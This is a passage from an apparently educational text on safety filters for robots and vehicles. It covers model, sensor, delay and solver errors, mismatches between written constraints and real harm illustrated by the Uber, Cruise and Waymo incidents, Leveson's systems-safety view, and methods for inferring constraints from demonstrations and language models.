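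Assuming the worst about the road isn't always safe either. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained a neural value function that takes the assumed tyre grip as an input. They then simulated a car that had to stay on a track, with a controller that always ran off it without the filter. They tried 81 combinations of true and assumed grip, with 30 runs each, including these:

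| True friction coefficient | Assumed friction coefficient | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

The filter intervened too little when the assumed grip was too high. When the assumed grip was too low, the filter intervened more often, but its corrections were meant for a more slippery road and could also take the car off the track. Braking early is always cautious in front of a wall, but on a track with an edge on each side, an error in either direction can do harm. Overestimating grip on an already slippery road was the more serious mistake. Using the worst value within 10% of the assumed grip reduced the average speed only slightly on tracks absent from training, from 13.07 to 12.66 metres per second, with no violations either way when the assumed grip was correct.

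### Random disturbances

Some disturbances have no known upper limit. If arbitrarily large ones are possible, one of them will eventually push the machine out of its safe set, whatever the filter does. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, therefore guarantee safety only with a certain probability and for a limited number of steps. If each step is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine stays safe for H steps with probability at least

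(1 − δ)^H

With δ = 0.1, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 12%. A machine that takes ten steps per second would need δ to be about 1.4 in a million to guarantee 95% for one hour. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (Liao and Yang, 2026) bounds a vehicle's risk at about 2% per step and reports no violations in high-fidelity simulations. By the same calculation, however, its bound guarantees only a 13% probability of safety over 100 steps.

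Mestres, Werner and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot on a sideways-sloping ramp covered with slippery plates. The robot had to walk 3 metres within a strip 1 metre wide. Without a filter, it consistently slid out of the strip, and a barrier filter that ignored the disturbance didn't prevent this. With a filter whose margin was based on 5,000 recorded steps, the robot succeeded in four of five runs. This is a small sample, and because the recorded steps came from the same course, the result doesn't show how the robot would do on a different ramp.

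This caution had a drawback in simulations of four versions of the filter, where those with fewer violations generally ran out of permitted actions at lower noise levels.

### Errors in the measured state

Even a perfect model gives the wrong answer if the filter applies it to the wrong state. On a dry road, if a sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 1 metre, the car starts emergency braking 9 metres from the wall instead of 10 and hits it at about 3.2 metres per second.

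If the distance reading can be wrong by up to 1 metre and the speed reading by up to 1 metre per second, the filter must treat the car as 1 metre closer and 1 metre per second faster than measured. At a measured 10 metres per second, the car then needs 1 + 11²/10 = 13.1 metres instead of 10.

A *measurement-robust* barrier function generalises this calculation. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced it for systems that estimate their state from data such as camera images. The filter evaluates everything at the estimated state and requires

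∇h·(f + ga) − (p + q‖a‖) ≥ −αh

where p and q are proportional to the largest possible estimation error. The term q‖a‖ is there because the effect of an action also depends on the state, so a larger action has a more uncertain effect. The permitted set is still convex, but its boundary is curved, so the half-space formula no longer gives the projection. If the error bound is too large, the set can be empty.

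In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the condition on a simulated Segway whose position estimate was always 0.4 metres behind its true position. The Segway left its safe set after three seconds with an ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust one. They also demonstrated the method on a real Segway that used a stereo camera.

A projection that accounts for sensor error needs a known bound on that error, which is hard to establish for a camera in fog or low sun. An attacker who can alter sensor readings can exceed any bound based on ordinary noise. The usual defence is to compare independent sensors with one another and with the model's prediction, and to stop the machine safely if they disagree.

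### Commands that are held or arrive late

The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall at the moment the filter computes an action. A digital controller then holds that action until the next step, but the state keeps changing. Suppose the car is 15 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, and α is 4. The barrier condition allows any acceleration up to 5, so the filter leaves a proposed acceleration of +1 unchanged. If the computer holds this command for half a second, the car ends up 9.9 metres from the wall at 10.5 metres per second. It now needs 11 metres to stop, so a collision is unavoidable, even with a perfect model and sensors.

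As *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out, meeting the condition only at the sampling instants is therefore not enough. One remedy is to add a margin for the motion between samples. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares h at the start and end of each step and uses a margin of at least

(steepest slope of h) × (fastest change of the state) × (sampling period)

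Halving the sampling period halves this margin but gives the computer half as much time for each calculation. The margin is often larger than necessary because it is based on the worst slope and speed found anywhere.

Delay has a similar effect. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the command, the car travels another 2 metres before it starts to slow, and an emergency stop that starts 10 metres from the wall again ends in an impact at about 4.5 metres per second. If the delay is known, the filter can predict the state in which the action will take effect and apply the barrier condition there. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) does this and adds a term for prediction errors. The filter cannot affect the first 0.2 seconds, so the car must already be safe for that long.

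In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) made a heavy truck follow the recorded motion of a vehicle that braked hard from 16 metres per second. A barrier filter kept the required distance in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the real truck, because the engine and brakes took time to deliver the commanded acceleration. The actual acceleration sometimes differed from the command by about 4 metres per second squared.

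### Errors in learned constraints

If the constraint is learned from data, its boundary may be in the wrong place. Suppose a network for the small cooling plant gives the second building's flow only 0.8 times its true weight in the cap. The learned constraint is then u1 + 0.8u2 ≤ 1. Projecting (0.9, 0.5) onto it gives about (0.72, 0.35), whose sum exceeds the true cap of 1 by about 0.07.

Projection makes such errors matter more because it puts corrected actions exactly on the learned boundary, where even a slight error can make them unsafe. Errors in a learned network also caused the violations that Oh and colleagues saw with their value-based filter. A margin helps, but its size again depends on an error bound that the designers may not know.

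Another approach is to design the network so that it can't make the worst kind of error, which is to make an observed obstacle look like free space. *ORN-CBF* (2025) does this by computing h as the measured distance to the nearest obstacle minus a learned amount that is never negative. The network can still underestimate how much room the robot needs to turn.

In the hardware test, a ground robot driving at constant speed had to avoid randomly placed obstacles. It succeeded in all ten runs with this filter, while three planners that looked ten steps ahead succeeded in two, four and seven runs out of ten. Model errors and sensor noise sometimes pushed the value of h slightly below zero, but a small buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions. Ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

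### When no safe action is left

Any of these errors can put the machine in a state where no available action satisfies the filter's constraint. For a car 8 metres from an obstacle and moving at 10 metres per second, the barrier condition with α = 1 requires braking at 6 metres per second squared, but the brakes can only reach 5. The solver then finds no solution, even though the machine still needs a command.

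A common remedy is a *slack variable* s, which lets the filter violate the condition at a price:

minimise ½(a − u)² + ρs over a and s ≥ 0, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh − s

This problem always has a solution, but violating the constraint now only adds a penalty to the objective. At 15 metres, where the barrier filter turned a proposal of +1 into −2.5, every extra unit of braking lowers the required slack by 2. With ρ = 1, the optimal action is to brake at only 1, although the car could easily brake at 2.5 and satisfy the condition. If the proposal is far enough from the safe set, the filter can therefore return an unsafe action even when a safe one is available.

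With a weight of at least 1.75, the filter brakes at 2.5. According to the theory of *exact penalties*, a penalty proportional to s doesn't change the answer once its weight ρ exceeds the constraint's multiplier, as long as a safe action exists. A penalty on s² leaves a small violation at any finite weight.

But the multiplier depends on the state. At 8 metres, a filter with ρ = 1.75 would brake at only 2.5, half the maximum, and full braking requires a weight of at least 3. The designer therefore needs a weight large enough for every state the machine might reach, including states it was not meant to enter.

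Slack variables can still reduce violations when the solver would otherwise find no solution. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* extends Dalal and colleagues' safety layer to several agents and reports far fewer violations with soft constraints. However, *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) states that even a heavily penalised slack guarantees neither safety nor a solution to the original problem at the next step.

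Wabersich and Zeilinger avoid this trade-off by adding an extra optimisation problem to the predictive filter, which the filter solves first, without using the proposal. The filter then chooses the plan closest to the proposal that allows no more violation than necessary. For the car at 8 metres, it brakes fully whatever the policy proposes. Sahin and colleagues' filter tests 129 candidate actions at every step. If none passes, it switches to a recovery policy trained together with the value function.

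### When the solver runs out of time

If the solver hasn't finished when the next command is due, the filter has no reliable answer, because the latest intermediate result may violate the constraints, as the unfinished alternating projections did. Filters that do more calculation are more likely to finish late. In the simulations by Mestres, Werner and colleagues, three versions of the filter took about 4 milliseconds per step on average, but the fourth, which checked 113 recorded disturbances at every step, took 80. The time step was 100 milliseconds, so an unusually slow calculation could overrun it.

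The usual protection is a stored backup plan. In the earlier example, the predictive filter's plan for the car was 0, −5, −5, −5, −5. If the solver misses its deadline after the first step, the car executes the first −5. If the solver never recovers, the car follows the rest of the plan and stops at the wall. The plan must be complete and checked before the machine executes the plan's first action.

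This protection also has drawbacks. The car may brake harder than it would have with a new plan, and the stored plan ignores anything that has happened since it was made, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The stored plan also depends on the same model as the filter. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes driving on a highway that suddenly becomes slippery. Stopping is a valid backup on the normal surface, but if an obstacle lies on or beyond the slippery stretch, braking alone may no longer prevent a collision. This is a reason to keep several backup policies and simulate them in parallel.

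Engineers can also do calculations before the machine runs. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) does this for linear systems. Its filter needs far less computation at run time, but may intervene more often and more strongly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a learned approximation to make its filter faster, with a bounded error in safety.

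### Proofs about models and tests of machines

A proof covers every state and disturbance within its assumptions, but it can't establish that a real machine meets those assumptions. Testing the machine shows how it behaves, but only under the conditions tested. Alan and colleagues' truck illustrates how much a proof and a test can differ.

After the first filter failed, they added a term ‖∇h·g‖²/ε to the right side of the barrier condition. A smaller ε gives a larger margin. An error of size w can lower dh/dt by at most w‖∇h·g‖, and the new term offsets all but at most εw²/4 of this, so h can't fall below −εw²/(4α). They set w to 4.5, slightly above the largest error they had measured, and α to 0.1. With ε = 4, the guarantee is h ≥ −202.5, which would allow the truck to be 202.5 metres closer than the required distance. The truck was following at about 30 metres, so this guarantee is practically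 meaningless.

They also tried versions in which ε decreases as the truck gets closer, at a rate set by a second parameter, λ. They tested nine settings, with three runs each. Five settings kept h above zero and four did not. These are some of the results, in metres:

| ε at h = 0 | λ | Guaranteed minimum of h | Lowest h measured | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
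| 4 | 0 | −202.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 | 0.35 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 | −1.3 | 2.2 |

The setting with the strongest guarantee of the nine violated the limit on the road, while the setting with a guarantee of −202.5 did not. Both results are consistent with the proof, which only gives a lower bound. The proof also depends on the value of 4.5 measured in tests on the truck. Worn brakes or a heavy trailer could make that value wrong.

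Sahin and colleagues' hardware test gives stronger evidence about how a real machine behaves, but it comes without a proof, and they call their learned value function uncertified. On an oval track, a professional driver tried to force a full-size car out of its lane, and the filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time. In every session, all on dry pavement, the car's centre of gravity stayed inside the lane, even when the assumed friction coefficient was 0.80 or 1.00 instead of the measured 0.92. In simulation, the first failures had appeared at assumed values of 0.72 and 1.12, which they did not try on the real car.

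## How can every constraint hold while someone is still harmed?

If the model is exact, the sensors are perfect and the solver always finishes in time, the filter keeps the machine out of the failure set forever. The designers choose which states belong to that set, so the guarantee protects everyone only if they included every state in which someone is harmed. No calculation inside the model can establish that they did, because the model contains only what they wrote down.

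Suppose the car starts 15 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, with a barrier filter, α = 1 and a policy that keeps proposing +1. After one second it is 6.5 metres from the wall and still moving at 6.8 metres per second, or about 24 kilometres per hour. If a person is standing there, the car hits them. At the moment of impact h is about 1.9, the barrier condition has held throughout and the brakes have stayed within their limit. The designers declared only the wall, so F contains only the states with d < 0.

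### Where constraints and harm come apart

The gaps in this section remain even when the model, sensors and solver all work. In the previous section's failures, the designers had identified the right hazard, but one of these components failed.

A designer can leave a variable out of the state. On a city bus, the car's filter may command braking at 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, at any moment. The bus stops short of the wall, but passengers standing in the aisle fall. The state contains only distance and speed, so the calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone is standing.

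The constraint may also apply to a quantity that is easier to measure than the harm. Suppose the small cooling plant guarantees its laboratory a minimum flow of chilled water. The water keeps the laboratory's samples cold by carrying away heat, in proportion to the flow times the water's rise in temperature. If the water normally arrives at 7 degrees and leaves at 12, but a fault at the chiller makes it arrive at 10 and it still leaves at 12, the same flow removes only two fifths of the heat. The flow constraint still holds while the samples spoil. The humanoid experiment with FAITH had a similar gap, since it did not measure the force of impacts.

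A constraint can limit the right variable but set the limit at the wrong value. A delivery robot might have a speed limit of 2 metres per second around people because its designers believe that a collision at that speed is harmless. If the highest safe speed for a frail person is 1.8 metres per second, a robot travelling at its limit can hit that person with about 23% more energy than they can safely take.

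A constraint can also apply to a list of people that leaves someone out. Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 1 metre from every person its cameras detect, and the detector was trained on pictures of people standing up. The detector classifies a worker who has collapsed on the floor as a pile of packaging. The list of detected people is then empty, so any distance rule holds, however close the robot gets to the worker.

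Harm may build up over steps that are each acceptable. For example, an assembly robot might hand a worker a 4-kilogram part every 30 seconds, under a limit of 5 kilograms per lift. In an eight-hour shift, the worker would lift 960 parts, or about 3.8 tonnes. A limit of C on the cost of each step guarantees only that the total over T steps is at most TC, which grows without bound as T increases. The constrained Markov decision process described at the start fits this kind of harm better than a per-step limit because it sets a budget for total cost.

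Finally, the correction may move the harm elsewhere. In the cooling plant, projecting (2, 1) to (1, 0) protected the electrical grid by leaving the laboratory with no cooling. An automated car that stops at the first sign of uncertainty will rarely hit anything, but the driver behind may hit it, or it may block an ambulance. When NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated hard braking and immobilised vehicles in Cruise's robotaxi fleet, it noted that both can increase the risk of a crash.

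### A correction that causes a collision

In these examples the filter mostly fails to prevent a harm. It can also turn a harmless action into a harmful one.

A small robot, treated as a point, stands at the origin of a flat floor, and its proposed move is (2, 1). The only written constraint is u1 + u2 ≤ 1, which keeps the robot behind a diagonal line on the floor. A bystander, whom the model doesn't include, occupies a circle of radius 0.3 centred on (1, 0). The straight path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) passes 1/√5, or about 0.45, from the bystander's centre, so the robot would have missed them by about 0.15. Projection changes the move to (1, 0), the nearest move that satisfies the constraint. The robot then drives straight at the bystander and hits them after 0.7 units.

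The angle test showed that a correction moves the action closer to every point of the written safe set. This helps when the point is a good action, but the set also includes the point where the unlisted bystander stands. Every correction therefore moves the robot's destination closer to every unlisted hazard inside the set. Here the distance to the bystander falls from 1.41 to 0. Most such corrections won't end in a collision, because the destination can still be far from the hazard, but the filter has no tendency to err on the side of protecting the bystander.

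Action aliasing makes the problem worse. The proposals (1.5, 0.5), (2, 1) and (3, 2) are all projected to (1, 0). Their straight paths would have missed the bystander, passing the centre at distances of 0.32, 0.45 and 0.55, but after projection all three hit. A policy that varied its proposals among these three would still send the robot to the same spot every time.

Adding the bystander to the constraints may not prevent harm if they cover only the robot's destination. Suppose the designer forbids destinations within 0.3 of (1, 0). The permitted set is no longer convex, and two destinations tie for nearest to (2, 1), at about (0.79, 0.21) and (1.21, −0.21). The straight path to (1.21, −0.21) runs through the bystander, but the constraint still holds because it restricts only where the robot ends up.

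### Policies that settle at the limit

An error in a threshold does more damage when a learning algorithm is optimising against that threshold. Suppose the delivery robot's reward always rises with its speed, and the filter caps the speed at L. The best permitted speed is then L in every state where nothing else slows the robot down. Proposing a higher speed doesn't help, because projection returns it to L.

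As before, L is 2 metres per second and the true safe speed is 1.8. Suppose that before training, an operator drives the robot at speeds that are normally distributed with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The robot then exceeds 1.8 about 2% of the time, so the wrong threshold rarely matters. After training, the robot drives at 2 whenever it can, and the same error affects almost every step.

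Optimisation can also select for mistakes in the constraints. Suppose the robot can take either of two corridors of equal length, and the true safe speed is 1.8 in both. The designers' estimates are off by 0.2 in opposite directions, so they set limits of 1.6 and 2. A policy rewarded for speed takes the corridor with the limit of 2 every time, so the limit it uses is too high even though the two limits are correct on average.

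This argument comes from the mathematics of optimisation, and a trained network will match it only approximately. Other terms in the objective, such as energy use, may make a lower speed best. Exploration noise combined with a penalty on corrections also tends to keep a policy away from the limit. But a designer who wants a margin shouldn't rely on training to produce one.

Designers can allow for this error by setting a lower limit, which is the standard practice. If they suspect that their figure of 2 could be too high by as much as 0.3, they can cap the speed at 1.7. The policy then settles at 1.7, and no step exceeds the true safe speed of 1.8. However, every kilometre takes about 18% longer, even in empty corridors. The margin must also cover the whole error, because the policy moves up to whatever limit is set. If the true safe speed were 1.6, a policy capped at 1.7 would again exceed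 it at almost every step.

A margin also protects only against errors in the quantity it applies to. With the bystander at (1, 0), tightening the constraint from 1 to 0.8 moves the executed action to (0.9, −0.1), which still hits them. Tightening it to 0.5 moves the action to (0.75, −0.25), which misses them by about 0.05 but would hit somebody standing there. For a car in traffic, it may be unclear whether raising or lowering a limit is more cautious. A low cap on braking protects passengers and following drivers from sudden stops but increases the risk to whoever is in front.

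### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained a second-by-second record of what the system had computed. It appears in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In shortened form:

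| Seconds before impact | The system's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

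The system detected her almost six seconds before impact and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But it discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's label, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It could also assign an object a goal, such as following its lane, but crossing away from a crosswalk wasn't among the goals.

When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, rules limited how it could brake. The planner could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, a rate engineers call *jerk*. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the system suppressed its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the employee time to take over. If the collision was still unavoidable within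 the limits after that second, the system sounded an alert and began to slow down gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber introduced the suppression because it was worried that false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

The system followed these rules. The car had already begun to slow for a planned right turn, and it hit her at 39 miles per hour. The recorded speeds imply that it was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. If it had braked at once under its own limits, and the brakes had responded instantly, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour, because with a jerk limit of 5 the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking. With the jerk limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 miles per hour.

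Besides leaving out jaywalkers, Uber's rules did not account for how severe a collision would be. They distinguished collisions the car could avoid from those it could not, but gave no weight to slowing the car before an unavoidable one. The NTSB concluded that Uber's rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. The predictive safety filter with a second optimisation problem handles such cases better because it brakes fully even when the car can no longer avoid the wall.

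NTSB named the supervising employee's failure to monitor the road, rather than the braking rules, as the probable cause. She was distracted by a video streaming on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

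Uber capped its test cars at 45 miles per hour in Tempe, and this one was travelling at 44 to 45 until it started to slow for the turn. A controller that treats a cap as a target would behave the same way. But this doesn't show that reward-trained policies treat caps as targets, because the car had sped up in response to a higher speed limit on that stretch of road.

### The dragging in San Francisco

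On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked too late and ran her over. It stopped, then about a twentieth of a second later set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise commissioned a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence from their reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The car was pulling over to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. According to Cruise's own summary, the system was programmed to pull over because it had classified the collision as a side impact; another classification would have led to an emergency stop. A map error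 contributed by preventing the system from recognising that the car was already in the outermost lane.

The rule was to clear the road after a minor collision. This makes sense for most scrapes between vehicles, and Koopman suggests that public anger over stranded robotaxis blocking the streets may have encouraged it. But the rule did not require the car to locate the person before moving. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, and the system briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped when it detected a wheel slipping because of her body. Otherwise, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

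This resembles the robot and the bystander more closely than the Tempe crash does, because a manoeuvre intended to make things safer caused part of the injury. However, the missing constraint was only part of the problem. The side-impact label was also a mistake, of the kind covered in the previous section. Koopman also notes that the car may have broken a California traffic rule earlier, when it accelerated towards the pedestrian in a crosswalk because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. The omission in the rule let one wrong label lead straight to the dragging, with no further check.

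Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and that the report covers almost none of the dealings between them. Exponent's part is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present the most favourable picture possible.

The Uber and Cruise crashes are evidence about constraint specification, which a projection layer needs as much as any other filter does. They aren't evidence about projection itself. Uber's braking limits resemble clipping, and Cruise's pull-over resembles a fallback action, but the investigators don't describe a layer in either car that computed a set of safe actions and executed the one nearest to the proposed action.

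### A collision below the speed limit

In a more recent case, which is still open, a Waymo robotaxi struck a 9-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between two stopped vehicles. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, gives the robotaxi's speed as 17 miles per hour, where the limit was 25. The robotaxi braked before the impact, and the child reported minor injuries. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo says the child suddenly entered the road from behind an SUV.

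The collision happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 miles per hour. The danger from children crossing hardly changes over those 40 feet, but the speed limit rises to 25. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, says NHTSA will examine whether the car drove with "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and treats the posted limits as only one factor.

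It has not been established that the speed was too high. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as ongoing in April 2026, with no finding of probable cause, and a careful human driver might also have hit the child. The car was traveling 8 miles per hour below the limit, which shows that automated vehicles do not always drive as fast as the rules permit.

NTSB is also investigating Waymo over an incident eleven days earlier in Austin, Texas. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children, and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports no crash. The rule was adequate and nobody was hurt, but the car broke the rule because of a wrong input. Ranking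 the two incidents by violations would give the opposite order from ranking them by injuries.

### Leveson's argument and a reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that we should expect such accidents from complex systems. Leveson (2004) notes that investigators usually explain accidents as a chain of events, a model that works well when a physical part breaks in a fairly simple machine. Software doesn't break in this sense. It carries out its requirements, so when it contributes to an accident, the requirements are usually at fault, because they either rest on a wrong assumption about the machine or don't cover a state that the machine gets into. Making the software more reliable only makes it carry out those faulty requirements more consistently.

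Thomas (2016) gives an example from the Boeing 787 battery fires. The aircraft's systems shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, so smoke could not be directed out of the cabin. Thomas writes that "all software requirements were satisfied," but the requirements were unsafe.

Leveson (2011) concludes in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of the whole system, and that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A car that won't start is unreliable but harmless, while parts that each meet their specification can do harm in combination. In the example of the robot and the bystander, the policy's proposed action would have hurt nobody and the filter returned the correct projection, but together they produced a collision. In Tempe, each safeguard depended on the other. Uber's planner left emergencies to the employee, who had stopped watching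 a road that the planner usually handled.

Someone who favours formal specification can accept all of this and still argue that a wrong specification is a reason to write a better one. Uber's rules contained definite numbers, so investigators could identify what was wrong with them and engineers could change them. Uber removed the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, kept the tracking history when labels changed, and added jaywalking to the goals a pedestrian could have. It told NTSB that in a simulation of the crash the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records its statement that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. Those are the companies' own claims, but engineers can correct written rules more directly than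 a human driver's unwritten habits or a rule encoded in a neural network's weights. A proof that the filter works also lets investigators look elsewhere for the cause of an accident.

Leveson would agree with much of it. In a chapter of her book, *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, she asks designers to trace every design decision to the goals and constraints it serves, and to record the reasons for it. According to Control, a trade magazine for automation engineers, she wants industry to treat safety as a control problem instead of a failure problem. But she disagrees about how much anyone may claim once a system meets its constraints, and the two crashes support her view. The corrections came after one woman had died and another had been severely injured. Jaywalking was also a foreseeable hazard. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators had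 occasionally met people crossing in the middle of the block. Uber's training course prepared operators for this, but the company had not written the hazard into the software that drove the car.

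## Can constraints be made to match harm more closely?

Engineers have tried to find the constraints that a specification leaves out by inferring them from the behaviour of careful people, prompting a language model for them, training a classifier on examples of harm, or analysing the machine's task before it runs.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

People who do a job well often follow rules that they never write down. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer such rules by looking for rewarding behaviour that people pass up. Their method needs some demonstrations, a list of possible constraints and a known reward R. It assumes that a person chooses a path ξ with probability

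P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted paths. Ruling out a path removes its term from Z, which makes every remaining path more likely. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstrated path.

Suppose a hospital robot can reach the pharmacy through three corridors, which take 1, 2 and 5 minutes, and the reward is minus the time in minutes. Without constraints, the formula predicts that porters would choose them 72%, 27% and 1% of the time. But in ten recorded trips, porters always took the 2-minute corridor. The chance of that is about two in a million. If the 1-minute corridor is off limits, perhaps because it runs through an intensive care ward, the chance rises to 62%, so the method treats it as off limits.

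Closing the 5-minute corridor as well would raise the figure to 100%. A method free to choose any constraints would therefore always forbid everything missing from the demonstrations. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, choosing the one that most improves the fit to the demonstrations, and stop when the next would improve it by less than a threshold. In the hospital, closing the first corridor improves their measure of fit by 1.28 and closing the second by only 0.05. Their experiments used a threshold of 0.1, so the 5-minute corridor would stay open. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the same trade-off as a penalty on the size of the constraint set.

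That may be a mistake. Porters may avoid the 5-minute corridor because it is slow or because it leads past an isolation room, and we can't tell which from ten trips. Even the conclusion about the 1-minute corridor depends on knowing the reward. If porters merely disliked that corridor as much as 5 extra minutes of walking, the ten trips would have a probability of 52%, almost as high as with a ban. The difference matters for a filter, because a robot with an urgent delivery may use a corridor that porters dislike, but not one that is banned. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this *identifiability problem*, in which different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Algorithms therefore usually assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits.

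Scobee and Sastry's experiments show both kinds of error. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method found most of the constraints but missed a banned diagonal move, which nobody would have made anyway because it led away from the goal. Scobee and Sastry also learned a reward from people walking across a floor with no obstacle, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around one. The method detected the obstacle, but it left some of the obstacle's squares open and marked three free squares as forbidden. A single careless step onto a square would also have kept that square open, since the method can't forbid anything that appears in a demonstration.

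Testing constraints one by one becomes impractical when states are continuous. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a neural network to rate state-action pairs as permitted or forbidden. The algorithm trains a policy to maximise reward under the current constraints. It then adjusts the network to rate the experts' behaviour as more permissible and the policy's as less so, and repeats both steps. The two adjustments cancel where the policy already behaves like the experts.

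One test used a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Moving backwards was easier, but a hidden limit stopped the experts from going more than 3 units back. The robot matched the experts both with the constraint learned by Anwar and colleagues' method and with one from an adapted imitation-learning method. The researchers then transferred both constraints to a point robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. With their own constraint, both robots again reached expert level. With the other, they earned less than robots trained without any constraint, apparently because it ruled out too much. A count of violations alone would not have revealed this problem, since the robots never broke the hidden limit.

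A transferred constraint can also permit too much. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failure set. Good drivers whose cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared are never 8 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second. They would not have crashed yet, but they would need 10 metres to stop. A constraint learned from them therefore describes their stopping distance, v²/10. On the wet road, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop from that speed, but the same constraint would allow it to be 11 metres from the wall.

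*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still starts from the exponential formula, so it remains dependent on demonstrations. Demonstrations contain no evidence about a hazard that nobody had a reason to approach, and they make routine harm look permitted. If every recorded bus driver brakes hard while passengers are standing, the method can't learn that hard braking hurts the passengers.

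### Constraints from language and images

Language models have learned many everyday safety rules from text, such as not moving a cup of water over a laptop. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use one of these models, GPT-4o, to write constraints for a robot arm. Their software builds a three-dimensional map from camera images, with a label for each object. It then prompts GPT-4o to judge whether it is unsafe to hold the cup above, below or around each object. The software turns each "unsafe" answer into a region of space with its own barrier function. When GPT-4o's output calls for caution near an object, the software also lowers the speed at which the arm may approach the region.

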